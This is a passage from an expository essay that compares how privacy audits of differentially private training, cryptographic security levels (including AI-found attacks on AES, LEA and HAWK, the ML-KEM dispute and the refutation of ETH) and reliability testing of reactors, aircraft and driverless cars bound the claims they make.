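Some of the evidence suggests a real improvement. Once the filter drops a canary, that record no longer contributes to training, so an early removal leaves little for any attacker to find. This differs from defences that only hide a model's confidence. Modi and colleagues tried an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries under one such defence, and 0.95% under the filter (without DP-SGD's noise). They also designed a canary to evade the filter, but the filter still removed it well before the end of training. They found only weak traces of the canary in the model's losses on other MNIST records, such as the one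 it spares, and these traces disappeared under stricter statistics.

But canaries are unusual by design, and the filter removes unusual records. The true ε depends on the worst possible record, which may score just below the filter's cutoff. Modi and colleagues created this situation artificially by letting the attacker insert gradients and see the filter's settings. An attack with 500 canaries just under the cutoff gave the same audited value, 27.26, with and without the filter.

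Another attack used 500 canaries with gradients of size 1 and 600 with gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, leaving nothing to cancel the second, and the audited value rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These values measure the effect of hundreds of records together, so they don't contradict the proved limit of 10 for one record. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs, and a developer can rule out inserted gradients by computing all gradients itself.

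The size of the drop is also uncertain. The values in the table rely on two common shortcuts: choosing the threshold on the same models that the audit then tests, and assuming normally distributed scores. Modi and colleagues show that the normality assumption can fail when batches are random or when the auditor sees only the final model, and both conditions hold here. Choosing the threshold on separate models and using plain Clopper-Pearson limits lowers the unfiltered value for the blank image from 3.71 to between 0.07 and 0.67, depending on how many models are set aside. The filtered value is still 0, so by this stricter standard the filter moved the lower end of the interval by less than 0.7.

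The experiments are good evidence that the filter protects the kinds of records auditors plant. They don't establish that the true ε fell, and the only guarantee for an arbitrary record is still ε ≤ 10.

A record that the filter drops early leaks very little, but the model also learns very little from it. This disadvantages unusual people, whose records are more likely to be dropped. In a version of MNIST where 99.5% of each class had one colour and the rest had another, the filter removed every minority image and about 1% of the majority. When the minority made up a quarter of each class, it removed about 4% of the minority and 1% of the majority.

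### The audited value as a design target

Modi and colleagues propose that designers try to lower the audited ε as well as the proved one, partly because progress on the proved side has been slow. They write that no algorithm has beaten DP-SGD's trade-off between proved privacy and accuracy in a decade. In the results they cite for CIFAR-10, private training reached 60% accuracy at a proved ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. An audited value can also reflect the access that real attackers have, whereas the usual proof assumes the attacker sees every training step.

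They expect competition to improve the measure. Auditors would look for new attacks on the filtered algorithm, and designers would respond. Nearly all audits so far have targeted DP-SGD, so researchers have had little reason to develop attacks suited to other algorithms. If a defence withstood many serious attacks, theorists might find a proof that explains why.

They also warn that an audited value isn't a guarantee against all attacks and should change as attacks improve. A designer who optimises against a fixed set of audits may only learn to pass them. With the filter, the proved ε still holds if that happens. Many earlier defences against membership inference had no proved guarantee to fall back on when a new attack broke them. This is a good reason to publish both values. The audited ε alone would make the filtered model look perfectly private, while the proved ε alone would show no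 difference between the two models.

### Auditing a single training run

Training thousands of copies of a large model is impractical. Steinke and colleagues therefore train once, tossing a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it. They then guess which canaries were included, skipping any they are unsure about. If 85 of 100 guesses are correct, ε is at least 1.25 with 95% confidence, ignoring δ. On CIFAR-10, their method found a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, while the proved upper bound was 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

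Some leaks are hard to find in one run however good the guesses. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give three examples with no privacy at all (an infinite ε). One algorithm publishes a single record chosen at random, so the auditor learns nothing about the others. Another usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the whole dataset, which a single run will probably miss. A third publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Anyone who knows all but one of the bits can work out the missing one, but the auditor has randomised all of them and can only guess. Ordinary audits with enough runs would expose all three algorithms.

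DP-SGD has a milder form of the last problem because it adds many gradients together. Auditors can reduce the interference by having each canary affect a different parameter. Better statistical methods also help. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower bounds close to the proved values for several common private algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower bound of about 6.7 on CIFAR-10, where the proved value is 8 and two earlier one-run methods reached 4.7 and 3.3. Its method needs access to every training step and assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution.

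Keinan and colleagues hope that explaining these limits more clearly will stop developers from using audits as a "fig leaf" for algorithms with poor guarantees. A low audited value from one run could mean that the algorithm is private or that it leaks in ways one run can't detect.

### The NIST guidelines and VaultGemma

Official guidance concentrates on the proved bound. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. The guidelines start from the proved ε and the unit of privacy, which is the amount of data that the guarantee protects. They then cover what could undermine the guarantee, including faulty implementations and poor data security, but they don't make an audited ε part of the privacy claim.

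*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a proved ε of at most 2.0, with δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of the same name. This guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven identical sequences together, the guarantee is only ε ≤ 14, with a larger δ, because the bound on ε is multiplied by the number of sequences.

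The developers also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50-token openings from about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50 tokens. They found no exact or close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training had produced some. This is useful evidence about copying, but it doesn't change the interval for ε. The report contains no audited ε, so VaultGemma's interval runs from 0 to 2.0 per sequence. A one-run audit with planted canaries could have raised the lower end, but the developers would have had to add the canaries before training.

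## Cryptography: the best known attack and conditional proofs

The privacy guarantee for DP-SGD holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Everyday encryption has no such guarantee, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Cryptographers therefore measure how much computing an attack needs and state the result as a security level in bits. A scheme has n-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. At 128 bits, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try 2^128 keys. Losing one bit halves the attacker's work, and losing ten divides it by about 1,000.

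As with robust accuracy, the best known attack sets the upper bound, and the lower bound would have to come from a proof. In cryptography the upper bound is usually calculated, because nobody can run an attack of 2^128 steps. Cryptographers use theory and smaller experiments to estimate how much computation it would take, much as the engineer calculated how the clay would slip.

### What a loose reduction guarantees

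Most security proofs in cryptography are reductions. A reduction shows that anyone who could break the scheme could solve some mathematical problem, such as finding a short vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). The proof describes a program that solves the problem by calling the attack as a subroutine. If the problem has no fast solution, the scheme has no fast attack. The proof is conditional because nobody has proved that the problem is hard.

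The program usually takes longer than the attack it calls, say L times as long. If solving the problem takes at least 2^h operations, then breaking the scheme takes at least 2^h/L operations, which is a security level of h − log₂L bits. A reduction is tight if L is close to 1 and loose if L is large.

| Loss, L | Guaranteed level if the problem takes 2^128 operations | Problem level needed for a 128-bit guarantee |
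|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| 2^20 | 108 bits | 148 bits |
| 2^40 | 88 bits | 168 bits |
| 2^80 | 48 bits | 208 bits |

A harder problem means larger keys and slower programs, so designers often choose sizes as if the reduction were tight.

The loss can correspond to a real attack. Suppose that about a million people (2^20) each have a secret 128-bit key, which they use to tag their messages as evidence that they are genuine. The simplest proof for many users relies on guessing which user the attacker will target. The guess is right once in 2^20 times, so L is 2^20 and the guarantee is 108 bits. If everyone tags the same message, an attacker can collect the tags and try keys until one produces a tag on the list. Each trial has 2^20 chances to succeed, so the attacker can expect to find somebody's key after about 2^108 trials. *Another Look at Tightness* (Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred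 Menezes and Palash Sarkar, 2011) drew attention to this attack.

Menezes and Neal Koblitz had been arguing since 2004 that the phrase "provable security" overstates what the proofs establish. They pointed out that the assumptions are unproved, that a formal definition of an attack may leave out what real attackers do, that some published proofs contained errors, and that practitioners tend to ignore looseness when choosing key sizes. Oded Goldreich replied in 2006, in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that they had misunderstood theoretical cryptography and that their case against its theorem-and-proof method was philosophically flawed. Defenders of loose reductions argue more narrowly that even a loose reduction shows that an attacker can't exploit the scheme's design without making some progress on the underlying problem, and that the looseness may reflect a clumsy proof. This is a fair defence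 of the design, but the attack on tags shows why it doesn't justify the key size.

No practical cipher has an unconditional proof that it is hard to break. The one-time pad has a proof of secrecy, but it needs a fresh key as long as everything the users send. For other schemes, researchers lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds without assumptions, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity. A proof that a family of ciphers with short keys has no efficient attack would also show that P and NP are different, which is still an open question. With no unconditional proof for AES-128, the most widely used cipher of its kind, a strict interval claim would run from almost 0 to about 128 bits, although banks and governments rely on the cipher.

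### Seven of ten rounds

AES encrypts a message by repeating the same scrambling step, called a round. AES-128 has ten rounds, and each extra round makes the cipher slower and, as far as anyone knows, harder to attack. Researchers test the cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. So far, their attacks have been clearly faster than trying every key on versions with up to seven rounds, which leaves a safety margin of three rounds.

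Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a faster attack on seven rounds that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Earlier attacks stored a huge table of intermediate results and searched it for matches. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker needs only one lookup. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further optimisations the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, a gain of 7.6 to 9.6 bits.

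Under the threat model, the attacker can choose 2^105 messages and see each one encrypted with the same key. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. Nobody has run the full attack. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's code recovers the 24-bit key of a small AES-like cipher, and the company projected the resources needed to attack real seven-round AES from measurements of the attack's parts. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

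The attack made seven rounds easier to break and left the margin at three rounds. No one has proved how much security each of those three rounds adds, so the margin is a buffer chosen from experience and doesn't raise the proved bound.

An attack can also improve greatly without covering more rounds. The cipher LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on a 13-round version was infeasible because it needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports that Claude found a practical attack on the same 13 rounds, which needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Cryptographers therefore state how much data and computation an attack needs along with the number of rounds it covers.

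### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a new digital signature standard. Digital signatures show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The US standards institute NIST invited candidates in 2022 because quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In May 2026, HAWK became one of nine schemes to reach the third round, and the only one built on lattices.

HAWK's designers took a highly structured lattice and disguised it with a secret transformation. To recover the key, an attacker has to find a transformation between the original lattice and the disguised one, which is a version of the lattice isomorphism problem. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier, because the attacker would only need to find a short vector in a lattice of about half the dimension. They hadn't found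 a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge | 64 bits | 38 bits | 26 bits |
| HAWK-512 | 150 bits | 108 bits | 42 bits |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 bits | 182 bits | 106 bits |

The work needed to break the small version fell by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program should recover a working signing key for it in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The two larger versions, the ones meant for use, are still far too hard to break. Anthropic describes the effect as cutting the key strength in half, but the halving applies to the size of the lattice problem, and the security levels in bits fell by 28% to 41%.

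These figures also depend on what counts as one operation. If the 2^38 estimate and the running time describe the same computation, each operation takes one core about five microseconds, long enough for thousands of basic instructions. The estimates for the larger versions are in logic gates, a much smaller unit.

Only the demonstrated upper bound moved, because nobody had proved a lower bound. The assumption that failed was that HAWK's lattice had no symmetry an attacker could use. Even with a tight reduction from a lattice problem, the guaranteed security level would have depended on how hard that problem is, which cryptographers estimate from the best known attack. The new symmetry would therefore have lowered both bounds at the same time. Both would have depended on nobody having found a better algorithm, so they would not have been independent evidence.

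HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". Van Gent believes that he and Pulles were one modest step short, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. None of these near misses changed the published security level, but they were a good reason to expect it to fall soon.

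The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Doubling the size of its parameters would have restored the intended security but made HAWK too large and slow to compete. Ducas says that the team had deliberately pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and "went one step too far". Their security margin was too small to withstand one improvement in the attack.

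### How many bits ML-KEM has

ML-KEM is the lattice scheme that NIST has standardised for agreeing on a secret key over a public network. It is based on an earlier design, Kyber, and comes in three sizes, which NIST describes as at least as hard to break as AES with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys. To meet these requirements, an attack on each size must take at least 2^143, 2^207 and 2^272 logic gates, respectively.

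The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein disputes that ML-KEM meets them. In a message to an internet-standards mailing list in 2025, he cited a newly updated paper that used the same cost model as the original Kyber submission:

| Size | Required | Cost of the new attack | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber-512 | 143 bits | 139.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Kyber-768 | 207 bits | 195.1 bits | 11.9 bits |
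| Kyber-1024 | 272 bits | 259.7 bits | 12.3 bits |

The Kyber team's last analysis, in 2021, put the smallest size at 151 bits, with several uncertainties, so the estimate dropped by more than ten bits in four years. The new paper improves the dual attack, which the team had judged in 2021 to need significantly more computation than the main alternative, the primal attack. Bernstein adds that the computation needed for primal attacks has also fallen by more than ten bits, partly through a hybrid method that the team had not treated as a threat to Kyber in 2021. In February 2026, Bernstein (2026) pointed to another paper that removes a few more bits if its idea works. He expects this reduction to combine with a larger one from October 2025, and he wants NIST to withdraw its comparison with AES.

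Those who defend the parameters reply that the attacks haven't clearly broken the claimed security levels. In a comment that Bernstein quotes, a member of the Kyber team says that cryptanalysts would still have to gain a few bits before anyone could call the levels convincingly broken. NIST defended the smallest size in 2023 partly by arguing that counts of logic gates leave out the difficulty of using the enormous memory these attacks need. The dispute also has little practical effect for now, because 2^139 operations are far beyond any computer.

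Bernstein agrees with the Kyber team member's comment, because he thinks the cost estimates could be wrong by more than ten bits in either direction. With errors that large, it is hard to say whether Kyber-512, with a shortfall of 3.5 bits, meets its requirement. The shortfalls of about 12 bits for the larger sizes are better evidence against NIST's comparison, though not conclusive. He argues that the levels should have appeared as ranges from the start, which would have made the dispute much less sharp. Such a range would still differ from an interval claim, because both ends would be estimates of what known attacks cost, so neither would limit what an unknown attack might achieve.

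Quantum attacks add a separate uncertainty. In late 2026, Anthropic posted new quantum algorithms for module lattices, the type that ML-KEM uses. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that they don't break lattice-based cryptography, but this doesn't establish a lower bound on how hard it is to break. *Beyond LWE* (2026) makes the same point about another quantum algorithm, which seemed to threaten lattice schemes until researchers refuted it. The refutation didn't prove that the underlying problem is hard, so the paper traces which schemes would become insecure if somebody solved it.

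### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A conditional proof can also lose its support when its assumption turns out to be false, as happened in October 2026 to a large body of results in theoretical computer science.

The assumption concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on a list is satisfied. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the variables has its named value. Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, states that no algorithm does much better than 2^n when the conditions may name more variables.

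On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted both. Its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Fortnow had written in 2016 that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he lists some results that assumed ETH or SETH and adds that their conclusions may still be true.

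Some of these results concern lattices. Bennett, Golovnev and Stephens-Davidowitz (2017), in *On the Quantitative Hardness of CVP*, studied the closest vector problem, which asks how far a point is from the nearest point of a lattice. The rank of a lattice, n, is the number of independent directions in it. Assuming ETH, they showed that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. Assuming SETH, they showed that 2^n is essentially the best possible for almost all ways of measuring distance, but this result doesn't cover ordinary Euclidean distance. Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained hardness of CVP(P)*, extended the SETH result, and *(Gap/S)ETH Hardness of SVP* (2017) proved similar bounds for finding the shortest vector in a lattice.

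All of these bounds on running time have now lost their support. The reductions behind them are still correct, as *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (Hirahara, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out for the shortest-vector results. A fast enough lattice algorithm would still give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. But a fast 3-SAT algorithm now exists, so this implication is no longer evidence against a fast lattice algorithm.

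Losing these bounds did almost no harm to lattice cryptography. The reductions turn 3-SAT problems into lattice problems, so a faster way to solve 3-SAT doesn't make lattice problems faster to solve. The bounds also concerned the difficulty of finding exact or nearly exact solutions. As *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) explains, many lattice cryptosystems depend on the difficulty of finding rougher solutions, which may miss the best answer by a factor that grows with the size of the lattice.

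Even while the hypothesis stood, it didn't guarantee a useful number of bits of security. Bennett and colleagues note that an algorithm taking 2^(n/20) steps would make practical lattice schemes insecure. At rank 1,000, it would take only 2^50 steps. ETH didn't rule out such an algorithm, because n/20 grows in proportion to n. The older reductions from 3-SAT were also loose, turning a formula with n variables into a lattice of rank more than 1,000n. Even if 3-SAT took 2^n steps, a lattice of rank 1,000 would correspond to a formula with less than one variable, and the guarantee would be at most two steps.

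The new algorithm is just as remote from practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the variables and clauses number at least 2^131071, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that, under a simplified cost model, a broad class of related algorithms can't beat existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. ETH describes how difficulty increases as problems grow without limit, so neither the hypothesis nor its refutation determines how hard it is to attack a key of a particular size.

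Theorists quickly proposed a replacement. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithm doesn't violate. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They show that many of the old bounds survive under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. Their table of examples includes no lattice problem, but their method should also cover the closest vector problem, because the reduction from 3-SAT to that problem increases the size only by a constant factor. The new bounds are still conditional, and the replacement hypothesis could fail too.

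Proofs have also advanced. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that approximating the closest vector in a lattice is hard even when the allowed error factor grows as a certain power of the lattice's size. This is closer to what cryptography needs, but such results concern the hardest lattices, whereas a cryptosystem generates its keys at random. They also assume that P and NP are different, and they don't give a security level in bits.

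The collapse was at least easy to trace because the papers' theorems explicitly assumed ETH or SETH. Within weeks, other researchers could identify which bounds had lost support and which reductions still held. A conditional proof about an AI system would need to state its assumptions just as clearly.

### What a cryptographic claim contains

Cryptographers publish how much computation the best known attack requires, the assumption behind any proof, the margin and the date of the analysis. The date matters because Kyber-512's 151 bits and HAWK-512's 150 bits were both reasonable estimates when they appeared. Cryptographers have no unconditional lower bound to publish for practical ciphers. They also seldom give the probability that someone will find a better attack while the scheme is in use, and a security level doesn't show how much effort went into failed attacks.

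Readers often use a scheme's age as a rough measure of how much effort has gone into attacking it. Age is a less reliable measure now that an AI model can do in 60 hours what experts had not done in two years. The computing and expertise spent searching for attacks would be more informative, particularly for schemes that few people have studied. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July 2026.

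AI developers could publish most of the same information. Testers can date an attack on a chatbot and state its cost in money. A margin like the three spare rounds of AES would be harder to provide. Cryptographers can weaken a cipher one round at a time and see when attacks start working, but there is no agreed way to do this with a language model's safeguards.

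## Reliability engineering: failure-free testing and proved limits

Unlike cryptographers, who have many attacks to study, engineers who assess reactors, aircraft and driverless cars often have no failures to study. The failures that matter are so rare that a test usually ends before one happens. These engineers mostly face chance rather than an attacker who picks the worst input, so they can act on a confidence limit from a failure-free test, even though it isn't a proved bound.

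### Clean running for three targets

Under the zero-failure bound, showing that a failure rate is at most p requires about 3/p failure-free trials for 95% confidence and about 4.6/p for 99%.

| Target | Confidence | Clean running required |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 demands | 99% | about 46,000 demands |
| One failure per billion hours | 95% | about 3 billion hours |
| US road death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles | 95% | 275 million miles |

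A demand is an occasion when a safety system has to act, such as an emergency that requires a reactor to shut down. If engineers can simulate one demand a minute, 46,000 demands take 32 days. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to accumulate three billion hours.

A single failure during the test raises the number of demands required for 95% confidence from 3/p to 4.7/p. The figures also hold only if each kind of demand is as likely in the test as in use and the tester recognises every failure, two assumptions that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) spell out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

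### Driverless-car mileage

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation reported in 2016 that a driverless fleet that covered 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

This is almost the required distance, but it doesn't establish that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate. Waymo has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. If nobody had died, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show that its rate is lower.

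The mileage is large enough to assess more common crashes. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals were computed as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
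| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts, not uncertainty about the comparison, such as how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo raised the human figure for reported injuries to allow for an estimated 32% that never reach the police, but made no such correction for the other two rows. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found a smaller but still large reduction, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

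The miles also come from many versions of the software, which is a harder problem. The zero-failure formula assumes one system with a fixed failure rate, so a strict tester would restart the count at every release. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and it uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new release is safe enough. The mileage is good evidence that its releases have been safer than human drivers on average, but weaker evidence about the current version, which may have driven only a small part of the total.

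### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why a limit of one failure per billion hours is reasonable for critical aircraft systems. A system that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But they conclude that no existing method can show that complex software meets the limit.

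*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, which is 1.14 million years of testing on one copy or 114 years on 10,000 copies.

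Faster testing helps only with systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 16 days. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tester can't simulate its working life much faster than real time. A reactor's protection system is far easier to test because it may go years without a real emergency.

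Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by testing a program, fixing each fault as it appeared, and extrapolating the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six fixes. The fitted trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

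Data from a command and control system show the same slowdown at modest levels of reliability. After 40 failures and fixes, the program's estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

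The remaining hope was redundancy. For example, three teams could each write their own version of a program, and the system could act on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that this chance could be as high as 1% if the failures aren't independent.

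Different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can reveal dependence this strong but can't rule out weaker dependence. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, there would probably be none in a 100-year test, and a tester who then assumed independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

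These arguments show a limit on what anyone can learn by watching software run. They don't show that the software is unreliable, and they don't rule out evidence from design and proof. Years of service can eventually supply the hours of operation that testing lacks, but passengers are exposed to the risk while those hours accumulate.

### What regulators accepted at Sizewell B

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem partly by leaving software out of the calculation. The requirement of one failure per billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. Regulators instead assessed software by how carefully the developer had worked. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, acknowledging that the authority couldn't fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

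In the early 1990s, Britain's nuclear inspectors quantified the reliability of software for the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor has a computer-based primary protection system and a simpler secondary system that uses no computer. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

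The original requirement allowed the primary system to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The assessors therefore went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure.

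They did so without a statistical test, relying on the quality of the development process and an extensive static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) documents that analysis. Engineers put the software through about 5,000 simulated demands only after the reactor had its licence. That is slightly more than the 4,602 failure-free demands that support a failure probability of one in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence.

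The later test supported the decision, but supporting the original figure would have taken ten times as many demands. The backup made the weaker figure acceptable. A hardware system that works on different principles is less likely to share the software's faults than a second program would be, although Bishop and colleagues note that this one performed a narrower range of functions. They add that nobody recorded how confident the assessors were in the figure of one in 1,000, or how confident they needed to be.

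### When doubt outweighs the claim

Bishop and colleagues examine a common way of avoiding that question. An engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 claims only that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, and treats the weaker claim as certain because the hundredfold margin seems cautious.

The reasoning fails because the engineer hasn't considered how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases. Suppose that an engineer is 1 − x sure that the probability of failure on a demand is below y, and will commit to nothing else. In the worst case that fits this belief, the system fails at a rate of y if the engineer is right, and fails every time if the engineer is wrong. The probability that the next demand fails is then

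(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.001 and y = 0.0001, this comes to 0.0010999, or about one in 909. The engineer was 99.9% sure of one in 10,000, and the worst case is 11 times that. The doubt, x, accounts for about 91% of the total, so even a claim of perfect reliability (y = 0) with the same doubt would lower the total only to one in 1,000. In the example with the hundredfold margin, the worst case is about one in 100, ten times worse than the figure the engineer treated as certain.

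This is the simplest case of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few experts can justify a whole prior. In the conservative version, they make only one or two statements they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those statements and gives the most pessimistic result.

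Failure-free demands quickly reduce the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand. A system that always failed couldn't pass even one test. After 100 failure-free demands, the worst remaining possibility is that the 0.1% doubt is about a system that fails about once in 100 demands. The worst-case probability therefore falls from 0.0011 to about 0.000104. More failure-free demands can't bring it below 0.0001 unless the engineer also has some confidence in a lower failure rate.

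A second argument helps before testing starts. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, asks why regulators want extra evidence when a developer has already "proved" that an accident is very unlikely. The extra evidence is useful only if the proof might be wrong, in which case it limits how bad the system could be. In the example above, suppose the engineer is also certain, on other grounds, that the system fails on at most one demand in ten. The worst-case probability of failure is then 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.0002, less than a fifth of the earlier figure.

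Mathematical proofs need the same allowance, because the code may contain a bug like the one in Backpropagation Clipping.

Driverless-car companies similarly start with a few vehicles, which exposes few people while the cars' reliability is most uncertain, and expand the fleet if nothing alarming happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and others that this practice is inevitable, because any claim of extremely high reliability may be wrong. Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage.

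### Safety integrity levels

Industrial standards state reliability targets as bands. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the two scales of failure rate and the test length that would support the upper end of each band.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 99% confidence |
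|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 44 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 459 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 460 million |

The per-demand scale is for systems that act at most once a year, and the hourly scale is for systems that act more often or continuously. In these terms, the Sizewell B requirement moved from SIL 4 to SIL 3.

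A band resembles an interval claim, but its upper end is a limit that the system should meet, and its lower end only marks where the next level starts. Nobody has to demonstrate failures to establish the lower end. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) therefore lists only the upper ends.

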